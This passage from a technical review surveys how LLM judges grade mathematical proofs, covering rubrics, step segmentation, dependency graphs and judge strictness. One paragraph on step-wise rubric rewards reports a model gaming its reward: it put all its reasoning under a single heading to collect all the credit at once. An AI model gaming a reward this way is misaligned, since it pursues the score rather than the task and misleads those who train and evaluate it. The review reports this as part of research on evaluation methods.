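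The rubric mattered most for incomplete solutions. With only a general scale, the judge could distinguish complete proofs from incomplete ones, but it almost never gave less than 3 points, even to solutions that deserved 0. A rubric is therefore necessary for awarding partial credit but may add little for someone who only needs to know whether a proof is complete. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues had their human experts use marking schemes for a similar reason. They say that partial credit is otherwise highly subjective and varies between solutions.

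*Rethinking LLM Judges* (2026) found that simple procedures beat elaborate ones, which seems to contradict *RefGrader*. It tested five judge models, including DeepSeek-R1, on two sets of competition solutions with human grades. The most consistent strategy was comparative prompting, in which the judge compares the solution with a reference answer in a single pass. It ranked in the top three for all five models and first for three of them.

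Comparative prompting beat three well-known pipelines: G-Eval, in which the judge first writes its own evaluation steps; Chain-of-Verification, in which it checks its work by asking and answering questions; and Debate, in which several copies of a model argue about the verdict. None of these divides the solution into parts and adds up the points, so this result provides little evidence about criterion scoring. The instructions also differed between strategies, and comparative prompting is built around the reference, so its success is compatible with *RefGrader*, where the judge also graded from a reference in one call.

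The same paper found that, in single-pass grading, letting a judge reason freely before it gave a grade often made its scores less consistent and didn't significantly change their agreement with human grades. Telling the judge how to organise its reasoning often improved agreement, especially for models trained to reason at length.

A later paper, *Mixture of Graders*, compared 13 strategies on the same kind of material, including a benchmark of 500 problems with 1,000 annotated solutions. Comparative prompting was again the best strategy on average, but a different strategy was best on 76% of the problems. That figure overstates the potential gain from switching strategies, because one of 13 noisy strategies will often win by luck. Some of the variation is predictable, though. A small model trained to choose a strategy from the problem and its reference solution reduced the mean squared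 error by up to 27.8% compared with the best fixed strategy.

Extra model calls can also help a judge that scores the solution as a whole. In MABGrader, a method by Ospanov and colleagues, a model writes an argument for each possible grade from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair each grade is, and the program requests more ratings for the grades still in contention. MABGrader's weighted kappa was 26.4% higher than that of ProofGrader, the strongest earlier method in the study, and its error was 14% lower. Even so, none of the 20 models in the study agreed with the experts as closely as the two experts agreed with each other.

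A rubric helps only if it is well written. The MathArena team reports in *Beyond Benchmarks* that it initially underestimated how much this matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview drafted the rubrics from several reference solutions, and small phrasing problems often misled the judges. These problems became a major source of disagreement with human graders, so two studies of the same scoring procedure could reach different results because of a few words in the rubric.

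### Legal issues and essay traits

In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) compared scoring legal reasoning against a detailed list of issues with scoring it on a 0–10 scale. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract the issues decided in Korean court judgments, arranged as a tree. In one case, relatives of a dead man sue an insurer, and the main issue is whether the contract covers the death. The narrower issues below it include whether the cause was external. Other models received the facts of each case, predicted the court's order and gave their reasoning.

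Each judge checked whether the reasoning mentioned each issue and reached the court's conclusion on it. Mentioning the issues earned up to 2 points, correct conclusions up to 3, and the right final order 5. For comparison, the same judges also gave a single overall score from 0 to 10. For that score, they had the full judgment and descriptions of scores 0, 3, 7 and 10, but no list of the issues a good answer should cover. The judges had access to the court's reasoning under both methods, but had more detailed instructions when scoring by issue.

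All ten judges, which included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several small open models, agreed more with one another when they used the issue lists. The scores therefore depended less on the choice of judge, but this comparison doesn't show that they were more accurate, because it doesn't involve lawyers. Some of the extra agreement may come from the final order, which accounts for half the points and leaves little room for interpretation.

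Lawyers graded 44 of the cases with the issue lists. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.87 between two groups of lawyers and 0.62 to 0.74 between lawyers and the GPT and Gemini judges. Lee and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash was too lenient because it accepted legal concepts that were similar to the right ones but not the same. The lawyers didn't use the 0–10 scale, so we can't know from this experiment whether the judges would have agreed with them less on it.

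In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared the methods against expert grades, and their results favour whole-solution scoring. They tested five ways of using a rubric on argumentative essays, two sets of biology tasks and a benchmark of harmful requests, with GPT-4.1 among the judges. Putting a single rubric in one prompt worked best, reducing the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale compared with the baseline graders. Splitting the rubric into smaller criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods.

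The two arms used different text because decomposition turned the rubric into a new tree of criteria. If those criteria distorted the rubric, the scores would suffer even if scoring in parts did no harm itself. Dev and colleagues also found that an itemised list may help small models or tasks with many criteria, so the ranking may not hold for every judge.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) also reports higher agreement for whole scoring, but it tested whole and part-by-part scoring on different essays. Llama 3.1 70B, the best of five open models, reached a weighted kappa of 0.60 on essays with one overall grade. On essays with separate grades for several traits, it reached only 0.32 in one dataset and 0.41 in another. The two kinds of essays also had different writers, raters and scales, and any of these differences could explain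 the gap.

Kucia and colleagues' comparison of short and long prompts is more useful because it keeps the essays the same. The short prompt names the traits and the scale, and the long one adds the full rubric. For overall grades, the long prompt improved the agreement of all five models (Llama 3.1 in three sizes and GPT-OSS in two). For trait grades, it lowered the agreement of all five on one dataset and had mixed effects on the other. The rubric for the second dataset has a paragraph defining each of five levels for each of six traits, so the long prompt contains 30 definitions. Kucia and colleagues suggest that so many requirements interfere with one another. If they are right, a study that uses the full rubric for both overall and trait scoring may put trait scoring at a disadvantage, even though the instructions are equally detailed.

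Asking for several scores instead of one can also change how strict a judge is. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports an exploratory test in which 11 judges gave Portuguese essays both an overall score and scores for five competencies. Depending on the judge, switching between the two methods moved the average score by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores in one direction or 0.41 in the other, roughly 140 or 75 points on the 1,000-point scale. Anyone who corrects for a judge's bias would therefore have to measure it again after switching methods.

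### Does halo justify separate calls?

If judges are especially prone to the halo effect, that is a reason to use separate calls. A pre-registered audit, *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested whether they are. Its author fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. The 12 judges were six Claude models, three Amazon Nova models, two Llama models and Qwen3-32B.

The audit uses a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the trait's difficulty. It then takes the difference between each actual score and its prediction. Halo is the average correlation between a judge's differences on different traits. If a judge scores both grammar and organisation higher than predicted on the same essays, something other than the essays' quality is probably linking the scores.

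When the judges scored the same English essays on the same traits as the trained humans, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. In the planned comparison, the judges had seemed to show more halo than the humans, averaging 0.264 compared with 0.148, a difference just above the 0.10 margin the author had set in advance. But in that comparison the judges had scored Portuguese essays on five competencies, while the humans had scored English essays on other traits.

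The author added the second comparison after seeing the result of the first, so the reversal doesn't prove that judges show less halo than trained humans. But the audit provides no credible evidence that they show more.

Separate calls seem to reduce halo. In a further exploratory test, six of the cheaper judges scored 125 essays one competency at a time. Their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six. This is useful for a teacher who wants to know whether a student is weak in grammar or in organisation, but it doesn't necessarily mean the scores agree better with experts. Human raters' scores contain halo too, so a judge without it could match them less closely. Rao and Callison-Burch found little overall change in accuracy when their judges switched between separate calls and one call.

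### Why the studies disagree

The judge's information about the problem explains more of the disagreement than whether it scores the whole or the parts. In *RefGrader* and the legal study, only the arm that scored by parts had a specific list of what to look for. When Rao and Callison-Burch gave both arms the same criteria, most of the differences were small or uncertain. The strong results for comparative prompting fit this explanation, because a reference answer gives the judge information about the problem without requiring it to score parts.

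Some of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in the task. Listing the candidate's claims helps a judge find false statements, while listing the reference's claims helps it find omissions, so studies that call both methods "decomposition" can reach opposite conclusions. The effect of prompt detail also varies. A full rubric can improve an overall grade but make a set of trait grades worse, and a badly phrased criterion can mislead a judge whether it scores the whole or the parts.

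Scoring by parts seems to make little difference by itself when the judge has the same information, though none of these comparisons tests this directly on proofs. A direct test would use the same marking scheme in three conditions, asking the judge for a single grade, for the points under each criterion in one call, and for the points under each criterion in separate calls. Until someone runs that test, the best-supported choice for a proof is to give the judge a reference solution and a carefully worded marking scheme, and to ask for the points under each criterion in a single call.

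## How can a judge score the parts of a solution that has no marked parts?

Version B of the running example is a sound proof in a single paragraph, so a judge that scores step by step has no marked steps to rate. A program or a model can split the paragraph into steps, or the judge can read the whole paragraph and look for each criterion anywhere in it. Splitting works even without a marking scheme, but the score then depends partly on where the paragraph is split.

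### Cutting at line breaks and sentence ends

The usual rule is to start a new step at every blank line. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *Reasoning Jury* that the vast majority of published work uses this rule. In *TrajSelector* (2025), a typical example, a program cuts a reasoning trace at its blank lines, a scoring model gives each piece a number between 0 and 1, and the program combines these into one score for the trace.

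This rule takes almost no compute and always splits a given solution in the same places. A program can apply it while a model is still writing. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) uses it because it is the most common definition of a step in the literature. The system in that paper is meant to label each step as it appears and stop the model once it is only rechecking its answer.

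However, blank lines reflect layout, which may not match the reasoning. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows a solution by Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small and now old model that tends to put blank lines before and after an equation. Splitting at blank lines cuts one calculation into at least five pieces, most of which contain too little for a judge to assess. One piece contains only the words "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" and the next contains only the equation. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns that a judge may penalise a valid partial step only because the cut came at an awkward point.

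The same rule can cut through a block of code or a list of cases. If a writer uses single line breaks instead of blank lines, the rule may make no cuts at all. Wang and colleagues therefore cut at a blank line only when a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark comes just before it. This keeps "we have:" attached to its equation, but an unbroken paragraph remains one piece. They would prefer a specialised segmentation model, but use this rule because they don't have one. Their accuracy results don't test the rule, because they scored their system on benchmarks that already had marked steps.

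Splitting an unbroken paragraph at the end of each sentence gives a judge parts to score, but a sentence may contain several steps or only part of one.

For some purposes, the choice of rule for cutting a trace into steps doesn't matter. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, measured how a model's uncertainty changes from one step to the next. They cut traces at blank lines and report that their findings held with other ways of cutting. But they averaged the uncertainty within each step, and no judge had to decide whether a step was sound.

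### Letting a model choose the boundaries

A language model can divide a text wherever the reasoning moves on to something new, regardless of layout. Wang and colleagues decided against this because the boundaries change when the model segments the same trace again, and because the model may alter the text while copying it out.

Altered text is the more serious problem for grading. Suppose a model is segmenting version D, which never proves that k(k + 1) is even, and adds "since one of them is even" while tidying the third step. The judge would award three points for reasoning the solver never wrote. If the model drops a sentence, the judge can also deduct points wrongly.

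The safeguard is to require that the pieces, joined in order, reproduce the original exactly:

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = original text.

*Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) prompts GPT-5.4 to split reasoning traces into pieces. Every character must belong to exactly one piece, with no gaps or overlaps, and the model must not correct the text or remove filler and repetition. The prompt also tells the model not to stop at the first final answer, because traces often continue with more checking.

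A model can ignore an instruction, so a program should join the pieces and compare the result with the original. Xiong and colleagues discarded every segmentation that failed this test. The comparison has to cover the whole text, because the prompt from Pardinas and colleagues lets the model return only the beginning of a trace too long for one reply. A segmentation that passes may still have poor boundaries, since a segmenter that returns the entire solution as one piece would pass.

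Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems*, prevent the model from altering the text. A program first splits the trace into fragments at every sentence end and line break. The model then decides, for each gap between fragments, whether a step ends there. Each decision takes only one token (a word or part of a word), and the model never writes out the trace itself. Another model might still group the same fragments into different steps.

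*PDCR* (2026) describes methods that use the model's confidence in its next token to try to place boundaries where the model could plausibly have continued in different ways. This suits researchers studying their own model, but a student's proof comes with no token probabilities.

### Training a model to mark its own steps

Xiong and colleagues trained models to mark the steps of a solution as they write it. By their rules, a good step has one purpose, follows a continuous line of reasoning, and ends when the work moves to a new phase, such as from solving an equation to checking the answer.

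To make training examples, the researchers generated 16 solutions to each of 20,000 problems and kept up to four correct ones per problem. Llama-3.1-70B divided each solution eight times according to the rules, and they kept only the divisions that reproduced the original text. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B on these examples.

The trained models wrote solutions with fewer steps than the blank-line rule had found in the originals. The average fell from 9.6 steps to 6.0 for the smaller model and from 9.9 to 6.8 for the larger one. Accuracy on 500 competition problems hardly changed, rising from 44.2% to 44.7% for the smaller model and staying at 73.3% for the larger.

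The researchers also tested whether better boundaries produce a better judge. They labelled each step by having the model complete the solution 16 times from that point. One method counts a step as good if any completion reaches the right answer, and the other does so if the success rate stays above 80% of what it was before the step. They then trained judges from the 1.5B model, either by teaching them to copy the labels directly or by reinforcement learning, in which the judge writes out its reasoning and earns a reward when its verdict matches the label. The table gives the average scores on ProcessBench, the test of finding the first error.

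| Labels and training | Cut at blank lines | Steps marked by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Any success, copying labels | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Any success, reinforcement learning | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Change in success rate, copying labels | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Change in success rate, reinforcement learning | 31.0 | 36.2 |

The better boundaries helped only with reinforcement learning. They also reduced the number of steps to label from 5.5 million to 3.5 million, which matters because labelling took about 14 days on eight GPUs for the 7B model. ProcessBench supplies its own steps, so the experiment shows only that boundaries affect how well a judge learns, not how much they affect the grades a finished judge gives to new solutions.

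A model that marks its own steps doesn't help a judge grade a student's proof or a solution that another model has already written. The judge could split these into steps with the prompted segmenter that made the training examples. But Xiong and colleagues used that segmenter only on correct solutions, and a judge also needs good boundaries in flawed ones.

### How the cuts change the score

Cutting a text into more steps can raise the mean of the step scores and lower their product, as with the extra lines of algebra in version D. If one wrong step scores 0 and all the others score 1, the mean is 0.75 over 4 steps but 0.92 over 12. If every step scores 0.95, the product is 0.77 over 5 steps and 0.46 over 15.

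These effects can be much larger for raw reasoning traces. Xiong and colleagues report that the blank-line rule splits the traces of most open models trained to reason at length into more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens each. Many of these steps may add nothing. Pardinas and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to segment and classify the traces of one 15B model on competition problems, and found that 21.4% of the steps only restated earlier results or were filler. If a judge marks such steps as correct, the mean score rises even though the trace contains no more good reasoning. Steps that check an answer the model has already reached have a similar effect. In the correct traces that Belkhiter and colleagues studied, the models reached the answer within the first third of the steps on average, so most of the steps being averaged would come after it.

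The minimum step score and the position of the first error depend less on where the solution is cut. If a program splits a sound step in two and the judge accepts both halves, the minimum stays the same. The number of the first wrong step may change, but it still refers to the same passage.

Even so, the more steps a judge scores, the more chances it has to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, and these mistakes are independent. It will reject at least one step in 8% of flawless solutions with 4 steps, 22% of those with 12 steps, and 95% of those with 150. One wrong rejection is enough to lower the minimum step score or make the judge report an error that isn't there.

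A weighted sum over criteria avoids the problem because the marking scheme fixes the number of terms, so cutting the solution into more pieces adds nothing to the sum.

### Looking for each criterion in the whole text

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, use a judge that checks a list of criteria and reports where in the solution each one applies. Each problem has its own list, averaging about seven or eight items. Each item describes necessary reasoning, a mistake to avoid, or an optional good idea. They built the judge to supply rewards for training, but its output would also suit a grader.

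The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, receives the problem, the list and the full solution. For each item, it returns a verdict (true or false) and the number of the step most closely associated with it. The step number is 0 if the item concerns the whole solution and −1 if no step is relevant.

For version A, the judge should mark all three criteria as true and place evenness at step 3. For version D, it should mark evenness as false, again at step 3, where the unsupported claim appears. If a solution never mentioned evenness, the right reply would be false and −1. The codes separate a failed attempt from a missing one, which is useful feedback for a student. A program can also flag any necessary item that the judge marks as true but places at −1. One weakness is that each item gets only one step number, although the factoring in version A takes up steps 1 and 2.

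Two of the researchers checked the judge on 664 items from 100 solutions. They agreed with its verdicts on 89.3% of items (κ = 0.76). When both sides named a specific step, they named the same one 80.7% of the time. Some of those steps could have matched by chance, because the solutions had few to choose from (an average of 3.6 on one of the harder benchmarks). The figure also excludes items that either side placed in the whole solution or nowhere. When the judge graded the same items again, it repeated 98.3% of its verdicts and 99.7% of its locations, so most of its disagreements with the researchers weren't random.

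The locations matter in training because a single score for a whole solution rewards or penalises every step equally. In a sample of 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, a model judged 18.2% of the steps in solutions with a correct answer to be wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with a wrong answer to be right. Xie and colleagues instead credit each item to the step where the judge located it, and add a separate reward for the final answer.

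They compared this with an earlier method that used the same items and judge but combined the verdicts into one score. Average accuracy on six mathematical benchmarks rose from 69.0% to 72.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 73.1% to 75.8% for Qwen3-32B, both with thinking mode off. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the share of the smaller model's solutions that got stuck in repeated self-correction fell from 48.1% to 26.5%. The working also seemed to improve in a small sample, with a correct answer and no wrong steps on 14 of 30 problems under the new method and 10 of 29 under the earlier one.

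These gains suggest that the locations are useful even though they are sometimes wrong. The researchers measured the trained models' accuracy, so the gains don't show that the judge would grade like an expert.

The method also depends on marked steps. During training, Xie and colleagues prompt the model to begin each step with a numbered heading, and a tenth of the basic reward depends on using the headings and putting the final answer in a box. They acknowledge that the method may not work on free-form reasoning, and report no results on it. They also trained one model without headings, using an ordinary method that has no rubric. Accuracy was about the same without headings as with them (67.9% and 67.3%), so asking for headings seems harmless when the grader can control how the solver writes.

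Step numbers also affect the size of the reward, because the program compares the credit for each step with the credit for the same-numbered step in other attempts at the same problem. If one attempt starts by restating the question and another starts with the algebra, their second steps may have little in common. But when the researchers removed this comparison, the model exploited its freedom to choose step boundaries. It learned to put all its reasoning under a single heading, where it could collect all the credit at once, and average accuracy fell to 56.8%.

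### Grading version B both ways

The blank-line rule and the stricter rule that Wang and colleagues use both leave version B in one piece, so rating that single step amounts to scoring the whole solution. Splitting version B at sentence ends gives three pieces: the algebra, the evenness argument and the conclusion. Version A has four steps because it separates the substitution n = 2k + 1 from the algebra that follows.

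If the judge gives every piece 0.95 and multiplies, the same proof gets three different scores.

| Version and method of cutting | Pieces | Product |
|---|---|---|
| A, as numbered | 4 | 0.81 |
| B, at sentence ends | 3 | 0.86 |
| B, at blank lines | 1 | 0.95 |

A judge that looks for the three criteria should find the factoring in B's first sentence, the evenness argument in the second and the conclusion in the third. It should award 3, 3 and 1 points, for a total of 7, the same as for version A. It doesn't need step numbers. If it has to identify where it found something, it can quote the words, and a program can check that they appear in the solution.

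It is therefore better to leave the text whole when there is a marking scheme and the goal is a grade in points. Splitting it into parts is better when there is no scheme, or when someone needs to know where the first error is. Splitting can also grade an unusual proof more fairly, since a judge that checks each step of the argument from (n − 1)(n + 1) has no reason to penalise it for leaving out k(k + 1). If a grader splits a solution, the lowest part score or the first error is a safer basis for the verdict than the mean or product of the scores. Rerunning the segmenter shows whether the verdict depends on where the text was split.

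A grader can number the pieces of a long trace and use the numbers only to locate defects. In Wang and colleagues' system, several models read the numbered trace and list its defects, each with step numbers, a description, a severity and a quotation as evidence. The descriptions seem to help. When a model retried 877 competition solutions that the system had flagged, it got 71.2% right if told only which steps were faulty, and 76.2% if also given the descriptions and severities.

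## How should a judge treat missing labels, changed order and skipped steps?

A judge should not deduct points for a missing label unless the label stated part of the reasoning. Version B of the running example makes the same argument as version A without the step numbers, so giving B fewer points is a false penalty. Deleting a heading such as "Step 3" leaves the argument unchanged, but "Case 2: k is odd" states an assumption, and the lines beneath it may be false without it.

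Changing the order of the steps is harmless as long as a reader can still find non-circular support for every claim. Version C passes this test and version E fails it.

Skipped steps are harder to judge, because a missing step may be one that any reader could quickly fill in, or it may be the main difficulty of the problem.

### Dependency graphs

To find out whether the order of a proof matters, write down its claims and draw an arrow from each claim to whatever it supports. This is the dependency graph of version C:

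```
n = 2k + 1          →  n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1)  ──┐

├→  8 divides n² − 1
k or k + 1 is even  →  k(k + 1) is even    ──┘
```

A reader can establish these claims one at a time, taking each claim only after the ones that support it. The two claims on the left need no support, because one restates that n is odd and the other is a familiar fact about consecutive integers. The factoring and the evenness of k(k + 1) come next, and then the conclusion. Such an order exists exactly when the arrows contain no loop, and mathematicians call such a graph a directed acyclic graph. In C, the conclusion comes before the proof of evenness, but this doesn't change any of the arrows.

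Version E has a different graph:

```
n = 2k + 1  →  n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1)  →  8 divides n² − 1
                        │                   ↑   ↓
                        └──────────→  k(k + 1) is even
```

The reader can follow this argument as far as the factoring but no further, because the conclusion and the evenness claim each depend on the other. Reordering the sentences would not remove this circularity.

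Version E should therefore get 4 points, the same as D. It earns 3 for factoring, none for evenness, and 1 for combining the two facts correctly. It has already lost three points for its circular argument, so deducting more because such an argument can seem worse than none would penalise the same flaw twice.

A proof can be bad even if its graph has no loops. Each arrow must also be a valid inference, and each claim with no arrow leading into it must be given in the problem or acceptable as background. Version D's graph has no loop, but no arrow leads into its claim that k(k + 1) is even. Version C's claim that "k or k + 1 is even" also has no arrow leading into it. The graphs show that both claims lack support, but the judge can determine which of them needs it only from the marking scheme.

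*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) lists circular reasoning among the ways reasoning models' proofs fail. Judges don't always penalise it properly. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared the written justifications that human graders and language models gave when grading university-level proofs. The humans consistently took off points for circular reasoning and unstated assumptions, while the models treated a proof as a "bag of valid mathematical statements" and sometimes gave generous partial credit even after identifying a fatal error. A judge that reads this way would have trouble telling C from E, which make nearly the same statements.

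Some metrics make the opposite mistake and penalise any unusual order. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason about images and text, matches a model's steps to reference steps and lowers the score if they are out of order, based on the longest series of matched steps that follows the reference order. Version C presents version A's four steps in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. If A is the reference, at most three of C's steps are in sequence, so C would get 0.75 for order although its proof is sound.

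Among the models that matched the most reference steps, none kept more than 60% of the matched steps in order. The benchmark's creators interpret this as disordered reasoning. Some of it may be, but the metric can't distinguish a muddled argument from a sound one that takes the steps in a different order. Two small models got higher ratios (0.81 and 0.85) because only two or three of their steps matched.

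### Building graphs from reasoning traces

Drawing these graphs by hand for thousands of long reasoning traces would be impractical, so Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) automated the work in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*. Their program splits a trace at its blank lines, then adjusts the splits using words that often open a new step. Taking the steps in order, it has a language model identify which earlier steps each one continues from. To keep the prompt short, the program includes only the current line of reasoning and the ends of a few other branches. It then merges each unbroken chain of steps into a single node.

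A judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, uses the graphs to compare two traces for the same problem. To compare their overall structure, it reads a short summary of each node, with tags showing where the reasoning branches and merges. To compare the individual steps, it reads the full text along the main path to the answer. At each of these two levels, it judges which trace is more efficient and which is more effective, then combines the four verdicts into a preference. The researchers ran each comparison several times, with the traces in both orders, and kept only consistent preferences.

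They used 103,000 of these preferences to train a smaller model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, that scores a trace without the graph. On about 1,500 further pairs, it agreed with the graph-based preference 88.6% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2, reading the raw traces without the graph, agreed 78.6% of the time. Most of its shortfall came from 232 ties, and it agreed on 93% of the pairs where it chose a winner. These figures measure agreement with the graph-based preferences, not with expert graders.

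The scores do seem useful. When the trained model picked the best of 16 traces by Qwen3-8B on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), accuracy rose from 44.7% to 64.0%, even though the model had learned only from traces with correct answers.

But these graphs can't expose circular reasoning. Each step's parents must be earlier steps, so a graph can't contain a loop. In version C, the proof of evenness comes after the conclusion that needs it, and the program can't record that dependence. C and E could easily get graphs of the same shape. The model also chooses parents by continuity of topic and transition words, which may not match logical support. The method suits its purpose of finding wasted branches and abrupt jumps in long traces. To catch the circular reasoning in version E, a judge would need to let a claim draw support from anywhere in the text, then check for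 loops.

### What happens when the lines are shuffled?

Unusual order might seem unimportant to a judge if models could read a solution equally well in any order. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested how much order matters to a model that has to find the answer in a reasoning trace. Three models wrote traces for competition mathematics (AIME 2025), programming problems (CodeElo) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). The researchers randomly rearranged the lines of each trace, gave it back to the model that wrote it, and made the model answer without further reasoning.

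| Model | Mathematics: original → shuffled | Programming: original → shuffled | Science: original → shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0% → 78.0% | 55.9% → 46.3% | 58.1% → 55.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3% → 90.9% | 50.3% → 43.4% | 71.2% → 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7% → 89.7% | 63.5% → 61.0% | 78.8% → 78.8% |

Shuffling made almost no difference in mathematics. Chen and colleagues say that accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point across all three subjects, but their own figures show a fall of 2 to 10 points in programming, where lines of code only work in the right order.

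This experiment tests answer extraction, not grading. A trace usually states its final answer, often several times, and shuffling leaves those lines intact. When the researchers hid every occurrence of the answer, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy in mathematics fell from 91.3% to 73.3%, and also shuffling the lines reduced it only to 71.3%. So the models can often work out the answer from the other lines, even when they are shuffled. But a judge has to decide whether each claim is justified. Someone could extract "8 divides n² − 1" from a shuffled copy of version E without noticing that the proof is circular.

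Chen and colleagues conjecture that models treat a trace roughly as an unordered set of numerical and symbolic constraints. If models also do this when grading, it would help a judge grade version C fairly but make the judge more likely to accept version E.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tests judges by damaging good responses in five ways, including reordering their sentences. The judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, had to choose between the original and the damaged copy. It chose the original 81.5% of the time in English and 66.0% in Swahili. These figures pool all five kinds of damage, so they don't show how often it chose the original over a reordered copy, and they come from only ten original responses per language. The test also assumes that reordering always makes a response worse. That is reasonable for most prose, but version C shows that it may not hold for a proof.

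### False credit and false penalty

When a solution skips a step, the judge can give false credit by awarding points for reasoning the writer never had, or impose a false penalty by withholding points because the writer left out something obvious. Making the judge stricter usually reduces false credit but increases false penalties.

A simple rule shows how the balance should depend on the purpose. Let p be the chance that the writer had the missing step in mind, F the cost of false credit and P the cost of a false penalty. Crediting the step has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and withholding credit has an expected cost of pP. Crediting is cheaper when

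p > F / (F + P).

Someone certifying a proof that others will rely on might consider false credit nine times as bad as a false penalty. The threshold is then 9/(9 + 1), so the judge should credit an implied step only if the writer is more than 90% likely to have had it. For a tutor who considers both mistakes equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 70% chance that the writer of version D knew why k(k + 1) is even. In certification, crediting the step has an expected loss of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 and withholding credit has an expected loss of 0.7, so the judge should withhold credit. In tutoring, the expected losses are 0.3 and 0.7, so the judge should credit the step. A tutor can also ask the student instead of guessing, which is better.

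The costs here are only illustrative, and a judge may not be able to estimate p accurately. The rule applies only where the marking scheme allows it. In the running example, the scheme requires a proof of evenness, so D loses the three points however likely it is that the writer knew the reason.

What the solver was told beforehand affects how a judge should treat a skipped step. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of model-written proofs, warned its solvers that the judge would take a poorly explained step as one they couldn't explain. It also let them use well-known theorems without proof, such as those with a Wikipedia page. If a solver still skips a step after that warning, the judge has more reason to suspect a gap. Without such guidance, the judge may apply its own standard. The judge in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* was mostly accurate but tended to be too strict.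 It rejected one proof as incomplete for going beyond the conditions given in the problem, although the problem didn't restrict what a solver could use.

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a prompt's wording can shift this balance. Qwen3-30B-A3B, now an old model, judged 204 competition proofs as correct or incorrect under three published prompts. It judged each proof five times, and the majority verdict counted.

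| Source of the prompt | Share of accepted proofs that were correct | Share of correct proofs that the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench (general purpose) | 18.3% | 99.9% |
| The Open Proof Corpus | 22.9% | 100.0% |
| A Gemini-based proof agent | 57.6% | 87.1% |

For every 10 correct proofs in the set, the general prompt accepted all 10 along with about 45 incorrect ones. The Gemini agent's prompt accepted about 9 correct proofs and 6 incorrect ones. On this set, the general prompt would be better only if rejecting a correct proof were about 30 times as bad as accepting an incorrect one. But correct proofs were scarce, which gave a lenient judge many chances to accept incorrect ones.

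The strict prompt did much worse on a second set of solutions, to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. It accepted only 15.5% of the solutions with the right answer, while the general prompt accepted 74.9%. The share of accepted solutions that were right rose only from 58.2% with the general prompt to 64.9% with the strict one. Some of the rejected solutions may have reached the right answer through bad reasoning, but the strict prompt probably rejected many sound ones too.

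Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, made a judge stricter or more lenient without retraining it by shifting its internal activity. They found that the judge's tendency to accept or reject a step shows up in this activity just before it starts writing about that step. When they applied the same shift everywhere, a stricter judge caught more errors but rejected more sound solutions. They did better by first estimating from the internal activity whether a solution was correct, and then choosing the direction of the shift. In one of their examples from Qwen3-8B, the judge rejected a correct area calculation on the grounds that the solver hadn't said clearly enough which side was the length.

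### ProofGrader

Ma and colleagues did the most detailed study of how a judge's instructions affect its grades. They built ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs with expert scores, and used it to design a judge called ProofGrader. Three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote a proof for each of 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. Newer models have since superseded all the judges that Ma and colleagues tested.

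Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality. Experts with experience of national olympiads or the Putnam competition then scored the proofs from 0 to 7, and the average score was 2.38. They used the scheme as a detailed reference and gave credit for valid alternative methods. Two or more experts graded 41% of the proofs, and their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time before they discussed their differences.

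The marking scheme improved every judge. The table gives the mean absolute error in points.

| Judge | Problem and proof only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
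| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Five of the six judges did slightly or clearly worse with both documents than with the marking scheme alone. But the instructions also differed. The prompt with only the scheme included an instruction to follow it exactly, while the standard prompt with both documents included an instruction to use the scheme flexibly. All six judges gave higher scores under the second prompt, which worsened the grading of those that were already too generous.

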